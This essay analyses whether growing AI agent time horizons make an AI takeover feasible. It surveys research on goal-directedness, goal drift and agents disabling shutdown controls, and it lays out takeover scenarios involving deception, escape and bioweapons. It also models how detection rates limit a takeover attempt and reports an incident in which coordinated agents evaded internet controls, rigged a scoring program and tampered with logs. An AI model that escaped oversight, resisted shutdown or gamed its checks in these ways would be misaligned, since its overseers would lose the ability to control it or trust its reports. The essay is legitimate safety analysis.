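| Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Long tasks depend on it, but the score mixes it with ability |
| Initiative | Autonomy | Agents choose the method but never the goal |
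| Awareness of one's situation | Strategic awareness | Absent |
| Power to affect the world | Directness of impact, efficacy | Absent |
| Generality | Generality | Mostly absent |
| Acting against opposition | None | Absent |

Horizon tests come closest to measuring planning, but they score only the result, so an agent that remembers a similar solution does as well as one that plans. An agent can also pass every task without knowing who runs it or what it could gain by escaping its test environment. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, whereas an AI attempting a takeover would have to work out for itself what to do next, and people would change their behaviour as soon as they noticed the attempt.

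Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo asked sceptics in an online discussion what they expected to happen instead. One predicted that there would be no superhuman AI engineers before 2030 and that the time horizons METR measures would level off instead of quadrupling within a year. Kokotajlo, who gave even odds of superhuman coders by mid-2028, agreed that his forecast would move significantly later if horizons levelled off. METR's horizons grew about twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

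Another critic could imagine the trend continuing until a model beat METR's eight-hour tests 21 months later. But he thought that nobody would be able to replace a software engineer with that model, give it the information on the engineer's computer and reliably get a day's work out of it. He expected real-world agency to improve too, but to fall further and further behind benchmark performance.

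His prediction has been more accurate than the first critic's. Models passed an eight-hour horizon in less than a year, much sooner than he predicted, yet agents at OpenAI still failed most four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026. Whether the gap is widening depends on how reliable the agent has to be. An agent that cannot yet replace an engineer is poorly equipped to outwit a whole company. But the skills needed for the two overlap only partly, and an AI could become good at deceiving people before it could do an engineer's job reliably.

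### Do long tasks require wanting something?

Some researchers think the missing parts of agency will come with longer horizons. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023) that an AI's difficulty with long tasks and its apparent lack of desires are more or less the same fact. His examples of long tasks were new large-scale engineering projects and a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing.

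Soares argues that no long project goes to plan, because the world is full of surprises. If an agent picks a new target each time it meets an obstacle, it will rarely reach its original one. An agent that reliably finishes long projects must therefore keep returning to the same target after each obstacle. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

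Elsewhere, Soares explains why an agent can't avoid this by making a complete plan at the start. A plan for a series of biology experiments would need a response to every possible sequence of results, so it would soon become too large to write down. Something has to interpret the actual results as they arrive and decide what to do next, just as a chess program has to keep calculating during the game.

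Soares's second claim, for which he admits he offers even less argument, is that an AI may pursue a target other than the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but the humans it produced wanted things like good meals and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. An AI could likewise do well in training because of aims that only happened to go with high scores. Once such an AI is good at getting around obstacles, it would treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

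Kwa and colleagues found that o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4 did, which gives the first claim some support. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and measures each directly with small generated tests. Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench. Soares's argument would predict this correlation, but it would also appear if stronger models were simply better at everything.

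Critics replied in the comments that Soares had defined wanting too loosely to support his conclusion. A language model suggests ways around the obstacles to whatever goal a user gives it. By Soares's definition, it therefore wants whatever the latest user asked for, and a new prompt can change what it wants. Takeover arguments require an aim that people can't change, or can't detect. One critic accused him of switching from the first meaning of "wanting" to the second without saying so.

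METR's tests fit the critics' description well. A model repairs a simulation's input files, then moves on to a cybersecurity problem and shows no sign of still pursuing the first goal. METR supplies every goal. A long horizon therefore shows that an agent can take on an assigned goal and pursue it until the task ends, which is also what people would want from a reliable assistant.

Another reader described how an AI might complete a six-month project without wanting the outcome. A person rates each hour of its work by how useful it seems for the project, and training teaches the AI to do work that gets high ratings. The reader compared this to an employee who thinks only about the current assignment while a manager handles the long-term plan. Someone else objected that employees do want to please the manager. That is true, but an AI that wants a good rating for the past hour has much less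 reason to plan a takeover than one that wants a particular result in six months. Whether AI trained this way could compete with AI trained on final results is an open question.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, concludes that keeping an agent on course depends increasingly on the software around the model, which coordinates the work and recovers from errors, and less on the model's own reliability. It adds that the two are hard to separate. To the extent that engineers built an agent's persistence into this software, they can also give the agent a different goal.

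A later reviewer of Soares's post accepted the connection between long tasks and persistent aims but denied that it inevitably leads to disaster. An AI might also want to act with integrity, and might put that first when it conflicts with its other aims. Developers might find a way to build an AI that is persistent but won't betray them. Or people might choose to keep humans involved in long projects rather than build fully autonomous agents for them, though commercial pressure works against this.

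### What training on long tasks might instil

The critics' reply applies only to agents that get their persistence from imitating people and from prompts and software that engineers designed. One of the critics conceded in 2023 that it would stop applying if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues have since suggested that training agents with reinforcement learning may explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024, so the reply probably applies less well now.

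Reinforcement learning strengthens a task-specific goal only when the AI trains on that task. A general drive to score highly, or to gather resources and keep options open, would help on thousands of tasks, and training on any of them would strengthen it. After enough training, a prompt might only determine where the AI applies a drive it already has. Another of Soares's critics thought something like this was likely, though he expected it to come from success in many different situations and saw no special role for long tasks.

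But a disposition to follow instructions would also help on every task, and training would strengthen it too. An AI with that disposition and an AI that follows instructions because doing so earns a high score would pass the same tests and have the same horizon. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations in which an AI may not try its hardest at a task it can do, or in which the assigned goal conflicts with something else.

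### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the average result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, with heights of 6, 8 and 10 centimetres. Random choices give an average of 16 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to average 17.8 but actually averages 17.2, its goal-directedness is (17.2 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately could still score 1 by fully using the ability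 it has.

To find R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In the tower task, the models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of typically 10%. The researchers first asked the models only to estimate a block's height, and recorded their mistakes. They then simulated 10,000 towers built with mistakes of that size. In other tasks, the models divided the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random interruptions. The researchers ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

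Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even with so few blocks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then started building without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly from a given plan, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the plan. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

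A horizon test can't separate effort from skill, because an agent that gives up early fails just as one that lacks the skill does. o1 gave up early in half of the failed runs that METR examined, so some of the growth in horizons since then may have come from greater effort. Growth of that kind would matter more for a takeover than an equal gain from better programming knowledge because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an AI has to be strongly goal-directed before it will use harmful means to reach a distant end. However, they tested only goals given in the prompt, in a toy environment, on models available by April 2025.

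Behaviour alone may not show what an agent is aiming at. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may pursue a goal and still fail repeatedly because it lacks ability. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, small programs that try to read information about the goal from the model's internal activity before and after it reasons. In the behavioural tests, the agent coped well with intermediate goals, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals could distract it.

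### Do agents keep to their goals?

A takeover lasting months or years would require an AI to keep one goal while doing a great deal of other work. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a stock-trading simulation. The agent manages investments for a fictional firm, and its instructions give it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. News reports and emails from investors then push it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without telling it to change. The drift score is how far this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

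When the instructions merely stated the goal, all four models drifted. Drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make a profit. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most in the profit version. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only one nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit first so that they could reduce emissions later, and had to notice when to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), though it was sometimes slightly slow to sell its old shares. The drift seemed to come from agents copying the pattern of their own earlier actions,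 but Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive. The length of the text was not the main cause, because replacing the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length produced little drift.

Newer models do better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across settings.

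In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting switched to the new one. The two models that didn't switch may have missed the change or copied their earlier behaviour, and Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had noticed it. It would be alarming if an AI resisted a change of goal because it valued the old one.

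The profit-first experiment tests on a small scale how the AIs in *AI 2027* go wrong. In the story, things that are useful for almost any goal become goals in themselves, a process Arike and colleagues call intrinsification. Lifland told AXRP that his team had to pick something specific, and he put the probability of this outcome at perhaps 10 or 20%. In Arike and colleagues' simulation, the most capable agent showed the least intrinsification, the opposite of what one would expect if ability on long tasks brought such goals with it. But the goal they tested came from a prompt, and the agents ran for far less time than they might on an hour-long programming task, which can involve millions of tokens.

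Greater steadiness also brings risks. Menon and colleagues point out that an AI can't carry out a long deception if it keeps losing track of its goal. Reducing goal drift removes that obstacle, because an agent that can keep to an assigned goal for months could presumably keep to a hidden one too. Such an agent may also be harder to correct.

### Are failures on long tasks purposeful?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so consistently, as if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or erratically. They ran models at least 30 times on most questions and tasks, and split the error into two parts:

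error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much results differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose an agent's code passes a particular SWE-bench test in a fraction q of its runs. The error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so the incoherence for that test is q. Over many tests, incoherence is low if most failures come from tests the agent never passes, and high if they come from tests it sometimes passes.

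Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in all the frontier models and kinds of task they measured. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the rise, although longer tasks are usually harder. Among runs of the same SWE-bench task, those with more actions than usual were more incoherent but had about the same average scores. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

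Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, longer horizons would make a planned takeover less likely than *AI 2027* assumes, because an AI's behaviour would tend to become incoherent on long, difficult projects such as a takeover.

The measure supports this only in part, because it doesn't detect goals. A model that always fails a test because it lacks the knowledge has an incoherence of zero, just like one that always fails on purpose. An AI with a hidden goal might also look erratic if it acted on that goal only when it thought nobody was watching. And as horizons grow, tasks of a given length become easier, so AIs' mistakes on week-long tasks might become more coherent over the years even if their mistakes on the longest tasks they attempt stay erratic. Longer reasoning budgets and combining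 several attempts also reduced incoherence, so the behaviour of a single run may not show what a larger system could do.

### When the permitted route is blocked

If Soares is right, capable agents will treat rules as obstacles. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Instrumental Choices* with seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to save a machine-learning training run before a cost-control system stops it. The agent can follow the procedure by exporting the model or requesting an extension, or it can take the shortcut and disable the shutdown controls. The researchers recorded whether the agent finished the task separately from whether it took the shortcut, whereas a horizon test records only success.

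Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). These figures include some versions of the tasks in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases than in the ordinary version, with 210 runs of each. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

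This is some evidence for Soares's claim, since agents broke rules more often when rule-breaking was the only way to succeed. But even if all 86 cases had come from the version where the procedure was blocked, agents would have left the shortcut alone in 59% of those runs. An agent that simply removed obstacles would have taken it nearly every time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that taking a shortcut doesn't show strategic planning against people. Their tasks were short, so the results can't show whether agents with longer horizons would break rules more often. Running the same comparison on tasks of different lengths would test Soares's claim more directly than any of these studies has.

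### What four accounts of 2025 require

Takeover scenarios differ in how much of this agency they need. The table compares the race ending of *AI 2027* with three other accounts published in 2025.

| Account | Where the harmful aims come from | What AI does against people's wishes | Does one AI need a long plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Training turns useful means into goals | Deceives its developers, shapes its successors and eventually kills nearly everyone | Yes, over years |
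| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | A side effect of training | Escapes, provokes a war and releases bioweapons | Yes |
| The Sable story | A side effect of training on hard problems | Escapes, gathers resources and releases a disease | Yes |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No AI needs harmful aims of its own | Nothing that requires a conspiracy | No |

In *AI 2027*, the takeover requires patience but little open conflict. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs are in no hurry and wait until they can survive without people. In 2028, the United States and China agree to build new chips that will run only AIs with jointly approved goals. The AIs on both sides are misaligned, so the agreement gives power to AI with a mixture of their goals, while each government believes it has made itself safer. By 2030, people may still formally approve decisions, but they have little real control. This plan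 requires strategic awareness and years of consistent deception, neither of which METR tests for. Long horizons matter mainly earlier, when they allow AI to automate the research that produces these systems.

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) has a more violent plot. An AI called U3 hides its aims from the company that trained it and gets copies of itself out of the company's control. It then sets the United States and China against each other and releases biological weapons. U3 therefore has to act against opposition much earlier than the AIs in *AI 2027* do. A single discovered copy could alert people while they still had the power to respond. An 80% success rate on each step would be far too low for this kind of takeover unless the AI could recover from failures. A horizon test doesn't measure how well an AI would recover while people were hunting for it.

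In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use the story of an AI called Sable to illustrate how an AI could win. A company gives Sable a huge number of chips and some unsolved mathematical problems. While working on them, Sable begins to pursue aims its developers never intended. It later escapes, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. The story dramatizes Soares's 2023 argument, since the persistence that makes Sable good at mathematics also makes it good at escaping. It therefore depends more than the other scenarios on the claim that an AI able to do long tasks will also develop independent goals, which experiments so far support only weakly. A horizon test would measure Sable's progress in mathematics but would not detect its change of aims.

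*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes how people could lose control without any AI plotting against them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and think. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after human interests, and people lose the means to make them do so. Companies replace staff because their competitors do, and governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour can ignore them. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, kept to its goal and never took a forbidden shortcut. Longer horizons would still speed up the process by making more jobs worth handing over, but the danger would come from what people and institutions chose to do with obedient AI.

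## Could a takeover be assembled from shorter or less reliable tasks?

In most takeover stories, an AI has to succeed at many steps in a row, but an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, raised this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, when METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm online. He argues that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address it. Some commentators feared that the model had outgrown METR's tasks, but Marcus replied that there was plenty of room left at 80% success and even more at 95%.

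METR's measurements support him on this. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about four. However, 80% horizons have doubled about as fast as 50% horizons, so a stricter reliability standard delays when AI reaches a given task length but doesn't rule it out. The size of the delay at 99% reliability and the chance that an agent could complete a plan lasting months both depend on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

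### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule. Suppose an agent is equally likely to ruin a task in every minute of the work, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

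With o3's 50% horizon of 110 minutes, Ord's model gives an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes and a 5% chance of success on an eight-hour task. METR's logistic formula, with the slope from the earlier example, gives an 80% horizon of 22 minutes and a 22% chance of success on the eight-hour task. Ord's model predicts better results than METR's on short tasks and much worse results on long ones.

Ord's model also provides a rough answer to Marcus. Its 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of its 50% horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time of 2025, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lag would be less than two years.

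Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred his own because it has one adjustable value instead of two, but he did not test the fit formally. If his model is right, long tasks are probably chains of smaller ones in which failing any one fails the whole task, and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

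People did better on long tasks than they would have at a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant rate would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but his own squaring rule gives only 0.4%, so the gap is larger than he suggests. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. But METR's graph combines people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

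### What later tests found

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one value, k, to Ord's formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model, in which the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has gone without failing. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and dropped the constant rate. Agents do better on long tasks than he had predicted, and worse on short ones.

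METR's formula fits at least as well as the Weibull curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each was the better fit for seven AI models, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured METR's. The two curves are almost identical for success rates between 20% and 80% but far apart at the extremes. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's formula. That difference is 4.3 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Marcus is therefore right that METR's graph provides little information about high reliability, and replacing the curve does not fix this.

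Plans lasting months are at the other extreme. The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. It uses 0.6 for k and, for METR's formula, the slope from the o3 example, since neither value is available for GPT-6 Astra.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 6% | 20% | 23% |
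| Six months (1,000 hours) | 1 in 34 million | 0.8% | 6% |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 1 in a million billion | 0.07% | 3% |

If the failure rate is constant, a six-month plan has almost no chance of succeeding at present horizons, while METR's formula gives it about one chance in 17. There are hardly any data on tasks this long to show which estimate is closer. METR's formula also describes an average over many tasks, and some long tasks are easy for AI. A takeover plan is a single project, and one hard stage could ruin it even if the others were easy.

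### Does failure become less likely as a task goes on?

These differences between tasks also undermine Hamilton's conclusion. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on 73% of half-hour tasks. If that figure reflected a single constant failure rate, the agent would succeed on less than 1% of eight-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 25%, nearly all of which are in the easier half. The failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule it out.

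Zhao then looked at repeated attempts, which contain more information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. For the median leading model in METR's data, two successes were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests the failure rate rises as an agent works, or that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

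The evidence for a rising failure rate is fragile. On METR's newer suite, the rise was no longer statistically clear for any leading model once Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The analysis is also a single-author preprint, with much of the mathematics done by AI assistants, and it relies on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify. But none of Zhao's main tests found a falling rate, so there is no good evidence that an agent that gets through the first week of a project without failing is less likely to fail in each later week.

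To settle the matter, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with an artificial task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was a failure to carry out known instructions.

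If each step succeeds with probability p and no mistake can be repaired, the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run drops to 50% is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. Because small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete, Sinha and colleagues think short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

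The models they tested first did worse than this formula predicts. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the text got longer and partly because it contained the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models handled long text better but were still affected by earlier errors.

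Models that reason before answering did not have this second problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and no more than six for large models that answered immediately. If GPT-5 was equally likely to err at every step, it made about one error per 10,000 steps.

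This shows that the failure rate need not rise, at least when each step is trivial and the plan is given. Real projects may be different. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, found that failure became more likely as tasks went on, and that success could collapse in as few as 16 steps when the agents directed themselves.

### When a second attempt helps

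In Ord's model, a project split into ten one-hour stages is as likely to fail as a single ten-hour task, because a failure at any stage ruins the whole project. Splitting the project helps only if someone or something checks each stage and repeats the ones that failed. A project with ten stages, each 80% likely to succeed, has an 11% chance of success if every stage must work the first time. With up to three attempts at each stage and a reliable check, the chance is 92%.

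Some kinds of work are easy to check reliably. A program can test whether code runs, and Marcus attributes much of AI's recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification software. An AI trying to persuade an official or hide its intentions has no such test, and may not learn that a stage failed until people react.

Repeating an attempt also helps less if the agent tends to fail in the same way. Zhao reports, from Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If every stage of a ten-stage project were drawn from tasks near its horizon, unlimited attempts would raise the chance of success only from 0.1% to 1.7%. To do better, the agent would have to find a way around the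 stages it could not do. Taking a majority vote among several answers doesn't solve this either, and Sinha and colleagues found that it lengthened the runs only slightly.

The same consistency makes an agent more dependable once it has a method that works. In a preprint cited by Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes in four attempts shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. Under Ord's model, the factor would be four if all tasks of a given length were equally hard.

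The biggest difference between a test and a takeover is what happens after a failure. An agent in a test can fail harmlessly, but people who discover an attempted takeover may shut the AI down. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt at a stage ends the whole project. If the agent can otherwise keep trying, its chance of getting through a stage is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

where p is its chance on each attempt. For ten stages with p at 80%, this gives:

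| Chance that a failed attempt ends the project | Chance of completing all ten stages |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 11% |

A horizon test provides evidence about p, but d depends on how closely people are watching and what they do when they notice something. Successful steps can also give an AI away. If each of 100 steps carries a 1% risk of fatal discovery, an AI that makes no technical mistakes has a 37% chance of getting through them all. An AI could reduce this risk by waiting for safer opportunities, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do, but then it has to maintain its goal and avoid discovery for longer.

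Cyberattacks are one of the few areas where evaluators have tested long chains of harmful steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated 32-step attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AI models first completed it in 2026. This shows that agents can link many dependent steps in an attack, but it doesn't show how reliable they are at each step. If no mistake could be repaired, an agent would need about a 98% chance of success at each step to have an even chance of finishing, but an agent that can recover from mistakes needs less than that. Twenty hours is half the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, so the result is roughly what one would expect if horizons on METR's software tasks carry over to attacks of this kind.

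### Work divided among many agents

The calculations so far cover one agent doing one long job. METR's definition of a task excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so we can learn little from a time horizon about what a large group of agents can do. Searching a company's software for security flaws can partly be split this way, with each agent examining a different part, and most agents can fail without affecting the others. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

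Using the flaw is different, because later steps depend on earlier ones. But if the agents can share what they find, no single agent has to do the whole job, since one can record a partial result and another can continue from it. The record then serves some of the purposes of a person's memory on a long project, though mistakes in it can also spread. The agents still need to share an aim and agree on who does what, and METR's original horizon tests don't measure either ability.

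### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

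Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own environment, shared messages there, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to cheat that worked across the test they were taking. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs.

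Agents could use the board to build on each other's results, so the attack could last several days without any one agent having a horizon that long. A single agent's horizon would not have predicted what 700 could do. But the incident doesn't show that agents with short horizons are enough. Even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was over 11 hours, and the model mainly responsible for the attack may have been similarly capable.

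The agents also acted outside their assignment and worked against controls people had put in place, and METR's horizon tests include neither behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report says the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. The incident is stronger evidence of agents getting around obstacles than the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, because the agents broke into a real company's systems.

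OpenAI had opportunities to stop the agents sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In the terms of the last formula, d was low, because the agents could fail, and even be partly visible, without anyone ending the attempt. Outsiders can't easily judge how low. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the independent investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their report does not cover the earlier weeks in the same way.

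OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the agents' actions as unsafe. If so, customers' agents would be less likely to get as far. But this is the company's own judgement after the event, and it offers limited reassurance about takeover because the danger in *AI 2027* begins with models that a company uses internally for research. An internal research model was also mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

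### How far this is from a takeover

Writing in a personal capacity on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. The incident shows that agents can already cause serious harm without a month-long horizon, a human attacker or a plan to take power. A goal they could reach by cheating, a way to communicate and too little supervision were enough.

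Their aim was still much narrower than a takeover. The agents Greenblatt describes were trying to get a better result on a test, and they would have little reason to continue once it was over. The AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027* keep their own goals through years of other work and pass them on to their successors. A message board could help agents do this, because new agents could read what earlier ones had planned. But the new agents would also have to adopt the plan as their own, and cooperation on a shared test score doesn't show that they would.

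The agents also did not have to keep the access they gained. A company can shut out an AI that breaks into its computers, whereas a takeover requires control that people can no longer reverse. In three of the four accounts from 2025, the AI eventually kills most people or spreads a disease. That requires laboratories, factories or human helpers, and mistakes with these are harder to correct than a failed line of code. The UK institute's simulation and the Hugging Face attack took place entirely on computers, so they give no evidence about these steps.

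Defenders also learn from failed attempts. OpenAI's report lists stricter network access, better monitoring of its models' reasoning and a central team to respond to incidents. If these measures work, the next group of agents will be more likely to be discovered, even if they are more capable. An AI attempting a takeover would face this problem repeatedly, because each visible success would give people a reason to look for it and cut off its access.
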